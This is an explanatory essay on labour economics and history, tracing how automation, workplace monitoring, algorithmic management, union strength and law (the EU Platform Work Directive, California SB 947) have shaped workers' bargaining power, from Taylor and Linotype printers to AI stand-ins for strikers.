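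On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with an agreement to raise top hourly pay from $39 to $63 over six years, an increase of about 62 per cent. At the old top rate and eight hours a day, the strikers gave up at most about $14 million a day in basic pay. The cargo they held up was worth far more, although much of it was delayed rather than lost. The strike also came five weeks before a presidential election, and the White House pressed the employers to raise their offer instead of seeking a court order against the union.

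The two sides settled the harder question of automation in January 2025, and members ratified the contract in February. The contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on equipment that works without human involvement but lets employers introduce semi-automated equipment with commitments on staffing. This distinction makes sense as a way to protect bargaining power as well as jobs. A strike by trained drivers stops the cranes that need them, but a few managers might be able to supervise a yard of cranes that drive themselves.

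### Cognitive jobs and AI stand-ins

Few office workers can halt production as quickly as dockworkers or workers at a plant that makes key parts for many others. If a law firm's staff or a marketing department stops work, most of the loss builds up over weeks. Workers have workplace power when their absence quickly stops something that many others depend on, as with the staff who control air traffic, balance a power grid or keep a payment network running. Timing can also give workers this power. In the 1983 telephone strike, clerical workers had unusual leverage because AT&T needed them to carry out its court-ordered break-up.

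Air traffic controllers also show that workers in a strong position can lose a strike. About 13,000 of them struck in August 1981. Federal law prohibited the strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000. The government kept a reduced schedule flying with supervisors, military controllers and people who had not struck. It defeated some of the most skilled and best-placed workers in the country without any new machines. New Labor Forum notes that the number of large American strikes fell by 71 per cent over the following ten years, and attributes the fall to employers who followed Reagan's example. If that is right, automation explains only part of the decline in strikes, including the decline at refineries and telephone companies.

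AI systems could fill in for strikers, as Shell's engineers and secretaries did. To weaken a strike, they only have to keep the employer's losses below the cost of settling, even if they do the work less well than the strikers or are too expensive to replace them permanently. Office workers could therefore lose workplace power well before they lose their jobs. An employer that already uses AI for part of the work would have a substitute ready on the first day of a strike.

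Software engineers are probably in much the same position as the telephone repair crews. If a bank's engineers strike, its systems keep running, but faults and security holes accumulate. If AI agents can fix most of these, a strike would have to last much longer to hurt the bank. Control room operators are harder to replace during a strike, because a stand-in must handle rare emergencies and the law may require a licensed person. But a government can repeal such licensing rules, or relax them during a strike.

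AI might also create new mother plants. If thousands of companies rely on a few AI providers, the technicians who keep those providers' data centres running could stop far more work than the Flint strikers did. The technicians would have this leverage only while AI systems couldn't do their work and customers couldn't switch to another provider.

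## Managers' knowledge of the work, from Taylor to algorithmic management

The Flint strikers could use their position only by stopping work, whereas private knowledge of the job gives workers leverage they can use every day. It makes them harder to replace with other workers or machines and gives them some control over the pace of work.

In the base case, both sides can see the job produces 100 a day. Suppose instead that the worker could produce 130 at a brisk but bearable pace, but the manager believes 100 is the limit. The worker gets 65 and an easier day. If the manager learns the true figure, they can require 130 for the same 65. The job is then worse, even though the worker's pay, skill and fallback haven't changed.

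### Taylor's stopwatch

Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted managers to know how the work was done. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he estimated that in nineteen out of twenty workplaces people worked as slowly as they dared while trying to look busy. He also thought managers knew much less about the work than the people doing it. A large works might employ people from twenty or thirty trades, who had learned their methods by word of mouth, and there were perhaps fifty or a hundred ways of doing each part of a job.

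Taylor's method began with an observer who timed the work with a stopwatch. He didn't expect workers to do this themselves because, as he explained in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a worker who found a faster method would probably keep it secret to earn more. Managers then turned what the workers knew into rules, tables and formulas, which a planning office used to write out each worker's task at least a day ahead. Workers who finished the task correctly within the time allowed earned 30 to 100 per cent more than ordinary wages.

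Taylor's best-known example is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. About 75 men carried 92-pound bars up a plank and onto railway cars, and each loaded about 12.5 tons a day. Taylor decided that a first-class man could load 47. He chose a man he called Schmidt, who was known to be careful with money, and offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15 if he would lift, walk and rest exactly when told. Schmidt's pay rose by 61 per cent and his output by 276 per cent, so the labour cost of loading a ton fell from about 9 cents to 4. Taylor made it a rule to deal with only one man at a time, which made it harder for the gang to bargain together over the new pace.

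Loading pig iron involved almost no craft for Taylor to record, but learning how much a strong man could carry was enough to let the company get far more work for each dollar. Managers can therefore weaken workers by studying a job without deskilling it. Taylor's figures should be treated with caution because he told the story to promote his method. The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked his account against other records in 1974 and concluded that he had invented much of it.

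Many workers kept control of their pace long after Taylor, though such control doesn't always become leverage against the employer. The sociologist Donald Roy took a job in an American machine shop in the 1940s. When the superintendent demanded 25 or 30 pieces by eleven o'clock, the machinists nearby laughed, and one told Roy that the superintendent would not get what he wanted. Another sociologist, Michael Burawoy, studied the same shop thirty years later and found workers still had a good deal of control over their machines. They had made a game of beating their quotas, which they called "making out". According to Qin and Cheon, Burawoy thought this game gave workers real satisfaction while drawing them into cooperating with management.

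### Marglin and the first factories

In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that the first factories succeeded mainly because they let employers supervise workers, rather than because they were technically superior. Before factories, merchants gave spinners and weavers materials to work on at home, and had little control over how long people worked or how much yarn went missing.

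Marglin thought employers divided labour for similar reasons. Like Braverman's tinsmith, a family making pins could do one step for several days and then move to the next, which would save most of the time lost switching tasks. But a specialist who knew only one step needed an employer to combine it with the others. Marglin cited a cotton manufacturer who would not let even his manager know how he mixed the cotton, so that the manager could never take his business.

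Marglin's critics ask why, if employers contributed nothing useful, workers did not rent machines, hire someone with the necessary expertise and keep the profits. Part of the answer is that workers had difficulty getting credit. But employers also organised production, found customers and built mills around waterwheels and steam engines too large for a cottage. Babbage's pin calculation is also a problem for Marglin's argument, because its savings came from cheaper labour rather than closer supervision.

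Control and efficiency are hard to separate because effort is an input. If a factory gets twice as much cloth from people who work twice as hard, its owner may become rich without weaving more efficiently. The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 1994 that factory discipline made people work harder than they would have chosen to, and that they accepted it in return for higher pay. On that view, Marglin was right about what supervision did but wrong to think that only employers gained. Workers gained only if the extra pay was worth more to them than the freedom they gave up.

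### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The automation of machine tools after the Second World War offers better evidence about what managers wanted, because engineers had two designs to choose from. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists guided them by hand, which gave them considerable control over the pace of work. Engineers looked for a way to automate these machines while keeping them flexible enough to make small batches.

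General Electric (GE) and a few other firms developed *record-playback* in 1946 and 1947. A machinist planned the cut and made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then played back the tape to make copies. *Numerical control* was designed to work without a machinist planning the cut. Instead, a programmer in an office turned the engineering drawing into mathematical instructions and put those on the tape. John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a machine in 1952.

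The historian David Noble thought manufacturers abandoned record-playback partly because managers wanted to take control from machinists. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes GE's demonstrations of record-playback to potential customers, who showed little interest. One of them wanted a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control put management in charge. GE had good reason to care about this control, since machinists had led the largest strike in the company's history in 1946.

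Noble acknowledged other reasons for choosing numerical control over record-playback. The Air Force wanted complex parts that required cutting along four or five axes, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control also promised to save more on templates and on the fixtures that hold parts in place. The Air Force spent at least $62 million developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959, and paid to install more than 100 machines in its suppliers' factories.

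The Air Force's money explains more of the early history of numerical control than managers' wish for control over the work does. Many employers had trouble with skilled machinists, but hardly any would pay for the technology themselves. Before the Air Force began buying machines for its suppliers, only one machine-tool builder had put its own money into numerical control. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, point out that early adoption was largely confined to the aircraft industry, where many government contracts covered a company's costs and added a profit. They also note that the first machines made rotor parts with a precision that even skilled machinists could not easily match. Use spread with the cheaper machines that Japanese companies began to develop in the late 1960s.

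Noble's argument is stronger for shops that made simpler parts, where record-playback might have been good enough. Small firms never got the chance to try it, because one of the main producers of numerical control bought the company behind a promising record-playback system and shelved the system. The producer may have been protecting its own product rather than trying to control machinists. A specialist in numerical control wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument did not work for the machine-tool industry or the tool and die shops that supplied it.

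The evidence about how managers used the machines is more direct. Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators couldn't write the simpler programs. They said operators wouldn't know how to set the speeds, but he pointed out that operators already did so on ordinary machines. When they said operators couldn't understand the programming language, he replied that operators could often read the tape. The managers then smiled and admitted they didn't want operators to write the programs. This is one conversation at one plant, but the need to machine complex aircraft parts doesn't easily explain the managers' answer.

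### The skill left on the shop floor

Numerically controlled machines still required skilled operators, because cutting metal was less predictable than the machines' designers expected. Tools wore down, castings varied, and programs contained mistakes. Someone had to notice these problems and adjust the machine before it ruined an expensive part or damaged itself. Noble found that many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the new machines, then realised their mistake and raised the job's classification. Some gave the work to their best machinists for extra pay but kept the lower classification on paper.

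The operators also regained some control over the pace. The machines had dials for slowing the cut when the metal required it, and in many shops operators left these at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent of the intended speed, so that a machine with its dial at 70 per cent would run at 91 per cent. Other managers locked the dials, but this caused trouble because operators needed them to make usable parts.

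Noble compared GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway. The two had about the same number of employees and used similar computer-controlled machines. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, so a machine with a faulty program might stand idle all night. At Kongsberg, where the union was unusually strong, operators routinely rewrote programs to make them safer or more efficient. One programmer there said he did not mind the changes, because the operator knew the machine best.

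Looking at a larger number of American plants, Kelley found that they used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming. This suggests that managers who kept programming away from operators lost efficiency. Plants with better workers might have been more willing to let them program, though, so the practice may not account for the whole difference. In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, Kelley also concluded that neither strict Taylorism nor a clean break with it described American plants well.

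Even where operators kept their skill, there were fewer of them. Boustan and colleagues compared industries that relied on different kinds of machine tools, some of which were computerised sooner than others. From 1970 to 2010, the industries more exposed to computerisation produced more per worker, cut production jobs and paid a smaller share of their income to labour. Earlier studies disagree about the effect on skill. One found that machine shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, while another found that plants with the new tools required more skill from the operators they hired.

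### The premium for unobserved effort

In a 1984 model by the economists Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, an employer who can't see how hard people are working pays them more than they could get elsewhere, so that they have something to lose if a manager catches them shirking.

The size of this premium depends on four quantities. Effort costs the worker *e*, the amount of money that would just make up for the strain. Managers catch and dismiss a shirker at a rate of *q* per year. Jobs end for other reasons at a rate of *b*, and *r* is the interest rate. A worker who shirks saves *e* but may lose the job. The premium from keeping the job is worth premium / (*r* + *b*) in today's money, since it continues until the job ends and later payments count for less. The worker will make the effort if the expected loss from shirking is at least as large as the saving:

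q × premium / (r + b) ≥ e

The smallest premium that deters shirking is therefore:

premium = e(r + b) / q

Suppose effort costs 10 a day and *r* + *b* is 0.3. To keep the worker, the employer must pay the fallback of 40, plus 10 for the effort, plus the premium.

| Average time before managers catch a shirker | q | Premium | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 6 | 56 |
| 1 year | 1 | 3 | 53 |
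| 4 months | 3 | 1 | 51 |
| 2 months | 6 | 0.5 | 50.5 |

When better monitoring cuts the time it takes to detect shirking from two years to four months, the wage premium needed to deter it falls from 6 to 1. This happens even though the worker does the job just as well and is no easier to replace, and even if the employer never dismisses anyone for shirking. Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in monitoring, so a firm that already watches its staff closely has little to gain from watching them more.

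The wage premium is a rent that employers pay voluntarily because supervision is imperfect, rather than one that workers have won by bargaining. Unemployed workers may gain when it disappears, since firms hire more when labour is cheaper. In the model, unemployment falls when monitoring improves.

The calculation leaves out honest workers dismissed by mistake. Software that counts scanned packages might mark a worker as idle when they are helping a colleague or clearing a spill. If such mistakes add 0.3 to the rate at which honest workers lose their jobs, while shirking still adds a further 3, the job becomes less secure and so less worth protecting, and the premium needed rises from 1 to 2. Bad monitoring can therefore offset part of the employer's savings, unless workers have so few alternatives that they must put up with it.

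Some evidence suggests that pay follows this pattern. The economist Alan Krueger found in 1991 that fast-food restaurants owned by a large company paid slightly more than franchised ones, whose owners have more reason to watch the staff closely. But the two kinds of restaurant also differ in other ways, and the model is more useful for explaining why monitoring could reduce pay than for predicting by how much.

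### On-board computers in trucks

Long-haul truck drivers used to be among the hardest workers to supervise. A company could not see whether a driver was speeding, letting the engine idle or taking a long lunch. One common solution was to have drivers own their trucks, since a driver who pays for the fuel and repairs has good reason to drive carefully.

In the late 1980s trucking companies began to install computers that recorded how drivers handled their trucks. The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used US census surveys of trucks from 1987 and 1992 to compare parts of the industry where the computers spread at different rates. Where more trucks had them, fewer drivers owned their trucks, especially on long hauls. Company drivers with on-board computers also drove more economically than those without. Once companies could observe the driving, they no longer needed the driver to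 own the truck, and drivers who might have run small businesses became employees instead.

Drivers who lost independence did not necessarily lose income. In a separate study, Hubbard estimated that by 1997 the more advanced computers, which also showed dispatchers where each truck was, had raised the use of trucks fitted with them by 13 per cent, because dispatchers could match those trucks with loads more quickly. Companies pay many long-haul drivers by the mile, so less waiting could have raised their earnings, but neither study measured whether it did.

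The sociologist Karen Levy spent several years interviewing truck drivers and others in the industry about how computer monitoring changed the work. Federal rules limit most drivers to 11 hours of driving before a long rest. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, and because they were paid by the mile, they often falsified the records to drive longer. Since December 2017, most have had to use an electronic device connected to the engine. Companies often combined the legal record with their own tracking, which let dispatchers question drivers who said that traffic was bad or that they needed to sleep. Drivers still knew more than dispatchers about the road and their own fatigue, but they had lost much of their power to act on that knowledge without an argument.

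Drivers found ways around the devices. Some damaged them or logged in under another name to get more hours. Others kept to the legal hours, which the devices made visible, and drove faster to make up the lost time. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that after the rule took effect, violations of the limit on hours fell but crashes did not, and that unsafe driving such as speeding became more common among small companies' drivers.

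### Warehouse quotas and ride-hailing fares

On-board computers were an early form of algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors, rates, pays or dismisses workers. Amazon's warehouses use it to manage much shorter tasks. Workers carry scanners that record each item, and the system can measure their speed and the gaps between scans. Documents that The Verge published in 2019 showed Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. The system could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, though Amazon said supervisors could override it.

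The warehouse worker has lost almost all the private knowledge that the machinists in Roy's shop still had. But Amazon raised its minimum pay in the United States to $15 an hour in 2018, while this system was in use, probably because competition for workers and political pressure outweighed any saving from closer monitoring. Hourly pay also doesn't reflect changes in the pace of work. If a worker on $15 an hour has to handle 120 items an hour instead of 100, pay per item falls from 15 cents to 12.5.

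Ride-hailing companies also use software to set pay. Uber's British drivers used to earn a rate based on time and distance, minus a fixed commission, so they could work out what a trip would pay and what the company took. In 2023 Uber introduced a pricing algorithm that sets the fare and the driver's pay separately. Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied the change with 258 drivers, who had requested their records of about 1.5 million trips from the company. After the change, drivers' average hourly income before costs fell from more than £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation, while Uber's typical share of fares rose from 25 to 29 per cent.

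These drivers lost money and information. But the study compares pay before and after the change, so an increase in drivers or longer waits between trips could have caused part of the fall. The drivers who took part may also have differed from other drivers.

A company that knows which offers drivers accept could, in principle, use an algorithm to reduce their pay without monitoring their effort. Suppose a passenger pays 15 for a trip, the usual rate gives the driver 11, and this driver would accept as little as 8. A company that knows this could offer 8.50 and keep 2.50 more. The driver's alternatives are the same as before, but the company now knows how little the driver will accept. Uber denies using individual drivers' past behaviour to set their pay, and drivers cannot easily check.

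Drivers have sometimes exploited the software's limited knowledge. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, turned off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers turned their apps back on. Couriers for the delivery company DoorDash ran a campaign to refuse orders paying less than $7, hoping the app would offer more. Both tactics depend on drivers acting together, since one who refuses alone loses the trip. The tactics also give companies a reason to reward drivers who accept most offers.

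### The OECD's survey of managers

Algorithmic management has spread beyond drivers and warehouse staff. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains that the OECD defines algorithmic management as the use of any software that fully or partly automates a manager's work of assigning, monitoring or evaluating tasks. Of the American firms in the survey, 90 per cent used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

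The definition covers programs that suggest shifts as well as those that recommend dismissals, so the figures show how common such tools are but not how much power they have. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions. But about two thirds had at least one concern, such as not knowing who was accountable for a bad decision or not understanding how the software worked, which makes it hard for a manager to correct a score. The survey did not include workers, who might have given a different account, and it did not measure pay.

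Employers can use this information for more than supervision. They can train AI systems on records of how their best workers do the job, which extends Taylor's practice of collecting workers' know-how.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly tried to give workers information about the software and a person to appeal to, rather than limit what employers can know about the work. The broadest attempt is the European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*. It applies to people who get work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, and some of its protections extend to the self-employed.

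An EU directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use to monitor them and make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review. Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them* explains that platforms may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data when workers are off duty. The ban on monitoring conversations matters for bargaining power because drivers can't easily plan to turn off their apps together if the company is reading their messages.

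Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) lists Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted laws by December 1. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

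Since 2022, California law has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota, and has barred employers from enforcing a quota that keeps workers from taking legally required breaks or using the toilet. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to disclose quotas properly at two warehouses, and the company disputed the fine.

On September 30, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, which limits dismissal by software in most kinds of work. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text of the law, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must drop the result if that person can't. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the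 employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

The human check may be weak because the reviewer can corroborate a decision using the same data that produced it. A supervisor might only confirm that the scanner recorded 80 items when the target was 100, which would catch an error in the software's arithmetic but not a bad target. Employees' access to data is also narrower than in an earlier version, which would have let workers see their own data, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's April analysis, *SB 947* (2026). Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) describes the governor's wider set of AI laws as a partial victory for unions. One of the other laws requires employers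 to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

A union can agree to waive Senate Bill 947 if its contract provides other protection from algorithmic management. For workers without a contract, the bill leaves pay and pace largely to the employer. An algorithm may still raise a quota or lower a bonus without human review, as long as it breaks no other law. Ride-hailing drivers, whose pay depends most directly on an algorithm, probably get no protection from the bill, because it covers employees and California treats most drivers as independent contractors.

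## Unions, law and different outcomes from the same machines

Workers can lose bargaining power without any change in technology. If a new law makes strikes harder, or an employer stops recognising a union, the worker's share of the surplus might drop from one half to three tenths, which would cut the base-case wage from 65 to 55. Some economists attribute most of the recent decline in American workers' power to changes like these, and think people blame automation because it spread during the same decades.

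Trucking is a useful example because no machine could yet drive a truck. Until 1980, federal rules limited competition between American trucking firms, and the drivers' union, the Teamsters, won a large part of the resulting extra profit as wages. Congress then removed most of the rules. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1987 that union drivers' pay advantage over non-union drivers had fallen from roughly 50 per cent to roughly 30 per cent. Deregulation also let in new firms that charged less, so union drivers may have lost part of this advantage because there was less extra profit to share, rather than because their share of it shrank.

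In most industries, laws and machines changed together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Cotton spinning and printing offer better evidence because employers put the same machines into workplaces with different unions and laws.

### The self-acting mule

A spinning mule had a carriage that rolled out several feet, stretching and twisting hundreds of threads, then rolled back while the yarn wound onto spindles. On early mules a spinner pushed the carriage back and guided the winding by hand, which took strength and years of practice. In 1825 the engineer Richard Roberts patented a mule that did both automatically, and he improved it in 1830. Its supporters promoted it as a way to break the spinners' union. Andrew Ure, a chemist who admired the factory system, wrote in 1835 that it would restore order among the workers. Mill owners expected to hire women or teenagers to mind it at much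 lower wages than a spinner's.

In Lancashire they mostly failed. Men still ran the mules at the end of the nineteenth century, and their union was one of the strongest in Britain. Each man, now called a minder, looked after a pair of mules with two assistants, the big piecer and the little piecer, who joined broken threads. The mill paid the minder by the amount of yarn he produced, and he paid the piecers a fixed wage out of his earnings.

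The economic historian William Lazonick argued that minders kept their position largely because they were useful to mill owners as supervisors. An owner who got rid of them would have needed someone else to recruit and train the piecers and keep them working. In *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981), Lazonick notes that mill owners and piecers both tried to undermine the arrangement but failed.

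The minders' union also won district wage lists, which set piece rates for different machines and stopped an owner from cutting the rate whenever output rose. Owners could still get more work for the same money by buying cheaper cotton, whose threads broke more often. The union reported in 1889 that "bad work" had overtaken old machinery as the main cause of disputes.

Mule spinners in Fall River, Massachusetts, used the same kind of machine as those in Lancashire, where many of them had learned their trade and their union habits. But a small group of connected families owned most of the Fall River mills. The owners defeated a series of strikes in the 1870s and blacklisted union leaders, and their overseers kept more control over the spinners' assistants. The owners could also replace the mules with ring frames, a different spinning machine that women and teenagers could tend. Around 1902,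 an American mill superintendent told a visiting English journalist that he had dealt with troublesome mule spinners by having his staff smash a roomful of mules with sledgehammers after the spinners went home one Saturday. When they returned on Monday, they had no work. By 1913 ring frames held 87 per cent of American cotton spindles, compared with about a fifth of British ones.

According to Lazonick, a Massachusetts mule spinner in the 1890s earned 32 to 44 per cent more an hour than a minder in Oldham, a Lancashire spinning town. American wages were generally higher, so the gap doesn't mean the American had more bargaining power. The same figures imply that the Oldham minder earned about twice as much as his big piecer, an assistant who was often a grown man able to run the mules himself. Part of the minder's advantage therefore came at the piecer's expense.

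It is also unclear whether American owners switched to ring frames mainly to escape the union. Lazonick calculated that labour savings explained hardly any of the difference in how fast Britain and the United States adopted the frames. The comparison is stronger evidence about the self-acting mule, which made spinning easier in both countries but reduced spinners' bargaining power much less in Lancashire.

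### How printers kept the Linotype

Compositors, the printers who set type, succeeded for even longer. The first typesetting machines assembled loose pieces of type about three times as fast as a very quick compositor working by hand. They saved money only if low-paid workers, usually youths or women, sorted the type again after printing. History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded* explains that the London Society of Compositors never tolerated this, so London printers rarely used the machines. Some newspapers outside London, where unions were weaker, used them between 1870 and 1900.

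The Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886, cast each line of type from molten metal, so printers could melt the type down after use instead of sorting it. The main American printers' union, the International Typographical Union (ITU), accepted the machine but insisted that union members who had learned the whole trade operate it at union rates. Publishers had reason to agree because newspapers were growing quickly and trained compositors made good operators. In January 1904 the union's locals counted 7,129 typesetting and typecasting machines in their areas, of which 6,375 were Linotypes, according to George Barnett's *Machinery and Labor* (1926).

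The union could influence who ran the Linotype more easily than how many people newspapers needed. In Melbourne the machines arrived during the depression of the 1890s, and each replaced five or six compositors. The Age immediately cut its staff from 120 to 44, according to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city. American printers were luckier because the machines arrived while newspapers were growing and needed more type.

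### Newspapers without typesetters

By the 1960s computers could do much of the Linotype operator's work. The ITU's New York local, known as Big Six, struck in December 1962 and helped shut seven newspapers for 114 days. *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012) recounts that the strike also helped put four of them out of business. Even so, in 1965 the publishers gave up their right to introduce new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. When the New York Post tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of what the paper would save in wages, and the paper abandoned the machine. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that this alarmed the journalists' union, because its members would also lose their jobs if more papers closed.

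The printers' bargaining position weakened once journalists could type copy straight into a computer, because a compositor no longer had to set the words again. Even the fastest earlier machines had needed a compositor for that step. When the printers' union local known as Big Six struck the Daily News in May 1974, it discovered that the paper could print two million copies a day without the local's members, according to History of Information's *The International Typographical Union Local No. 6 Goes on Strike*.

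That year Big Six nevertheless got lifetime jobs for hundreds of printers at The New York Times, in exchange for letting the paper automate fully. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports that members approved the eleven-year contract, which also covered the Daily News, by 1,009 votes to 41. The Times completed the change in July 1978. The Washington Post, which employed about 1,000 printers in 1974, made a similar promise, according to APWU (2003).

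The guarantee is hard to explain by technology alone, since the Daily News had just shown that it could print without the union. The publishers presumably wanted to avoid another long dispute, and the union's existing agreements still gave it a say. The guarantee would also cost less each year as printers retired or died. If 5 per cent left this way each year, half would be gone within 14 years. Like the dockworkers' agreement of 1960, the contract protected people already in the trade and left almost no place for new ones.

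London's printers held out longer but ended up with less. The Times of London stopped publishing for almost a year in 1978 and 1979 in a dispute over new technology, and resumed without winning the right to let journalists type directly into the system. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company News International moved The Times and its three other national papers to a new plant at Wapping, in east London, which it had equipped in secret. About 5,500 print workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Members of the electricians' union helped run the plant, most of the journalists crossed the picket line, and the company distributed its papers by lorry instead of relying on unionised rail workers. The strikers gave up after a year. They received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

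Computer typesetting already existed during the earlier dispute, so its arrival can't explain why The Times failed in 1979 and succeeded in 1986. Between the two disputes, Parliament restricted sympathy strikes and picketing away from a worker's own workplace, and made unions liable for damages. In 1986 a court seized the funds of SOGAT, one of the main print unions. Secret planning and the electricians' help also mattered, and the new laws might not have been enough without them.

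### When there is no surplus to share

Law and organisation affected when the printers lost their work and how much they got for it, but newspapers in both cities stopped needing typesetters. The bargaining formula suggests why a strong union can protect pay for a long time and then have little left to bargain with. The table compares a strong union that gets seven tenths of the surplus with a weak one that gets three tenths. As before, output is 100 and the worker's fallback is 40.

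| Employer's fallback | Surplus | Wage with a strong union | Wage with a weak union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| 30 | 30 | 61 | 49 |
| 50 | 10 | 47 | 43 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The strong union is worth 20 a day to its members when the employer has no good substitute for them, but only 4 when the employer's fallback reaches 50, and nothing at 60.

A union can do better than the table suggests if it keeps the employer's fallback low. A contract that bans the machine leaves the fallback at 10 and the wage at 75. That works as long as customers can't go to a competitor that has the machine. New York's publishers had few such competitors in printing, but they also competed with television, which many readers turned to during the 114-day strike and never gave up.

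Union organisation delayed the loss of the printers' power until almost ninety years after the first Linotype, but did not prevent it. Someone who became a compositor in 1890 could work a whole career under union control of the machine. The union could do little for people who would otherwise have entered the trade after 1974.

### Policy or automation since 1980

The dispute over recent American history is about the same two causes on a national scale. Stansbury and Summers estimated workers' rents by adding up the extra pay that people earned in unions, large firms and high-paying industries. By their estimate, these rents fell from about 12 per cent of the income produced by non-financial corporations in the early 1980s to about 6 per cent in the 2010s.

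In the Economic Policy Institute's 2024 report *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer attribute slow wage growth to deliberate policy choices, such as letting unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value. They attribute almost none of it to technology. The institute receives some of its money from unions, which have an interest in that conclusion.

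Comparing Canada with the United States gives some support to the policy explanation. Around 1960, roughly 30 per cent of employees in both countries belonged to unions. The figure is still about 30 per cent in Canada but only about 10 per cent in the United States, although employers in both countries could buy the same computers and robots. Differences in labour law could explain part of the gap. In several Canadian provinces, for example, a union can win recognition by signing up enough workers, while American employers can usually insist on an election and campaign against the union first. But automation can still reduce some workers' pay in a country where unions remain strong.

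Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the main case for automation as the cause of changes in relative pay in a 2022 study of American wages from 1980 to 2016. They divided workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, ethnicity and place of birth, then estimated the share of each group's work that machines had taken over. A group scored high if it did a lot of routine work in industries where labour's share of income had fallen. These scores accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the groups' relative wages. The decline of unions explained little once they had allowed for automation.

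The labour share can also fall because a union has collapsed. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated their analysis using only the part of the fall that they could predict from industries' use of robots, specialised software and similar equipment, and got similar results. This makes it harder to attribute their finding simply to a loss of union power.

Both sides could still be largely right, because Stansbury and Summers ask why workers as a whole get less relative to shareholders, while Acemoglu and Restrepo ask why some workers have fallen behind others. Suppose weaker bargaining power lowers everyone's pay by 10 per cent, and automation lowers one group's pay by a further 10 per cent. A comparison between groups would show only the effect of automation, even though weaker bargaining power cost workers more in total.

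Union decline and automation can also reinforce each other. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in a later paper that employers tended to automate jobs that paid high rents, and that these lost rents accounted for about a fifth of automation's effect on inequality between groups. Since high pay encourages automation, a union that raises pay may lose the members it needs to protect everyone else. It would be arbitrary to attribute the whole loss to either the union's decline or the machines.

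Researchers could learn more by comparing places that used the same machine but changed their labour laws at different times. They would need workplaces that got only the machine, only the legal change, both, or neither. If pay falls by 2 per cent after the legal change alone, by 4 per cent after the machine alone and by 15 per cent after both, most of the 15 per cent fall depends on the two changes happening together. Researchers could also study jobs that machines could not do. If pay fell as much for cleaners and drivers as for machine operators after unions weakened, automation would be an unlikely explanation.

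Such a study should measure how much pay workers lose when they have to leave a job, since a fall in average wages could reflect either a lost rent or a lower price for the skill. It would still be hard to do, because governments rarely change labour laws at random. On the evidence so far, it seems too strong to claim either that technology has little to do with workers' losses or that unions could not have made much difference.

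### What union contracts say about AI

The Hollywood writers' strike began on May 2, 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the union demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, serve as source material, or train on members' work. Fortune (2023) reported that the studios had said it was too early to settle the matter and preferred to wait until 2026. The strike lasted almost five months, and the writers won part of what they had asked for.

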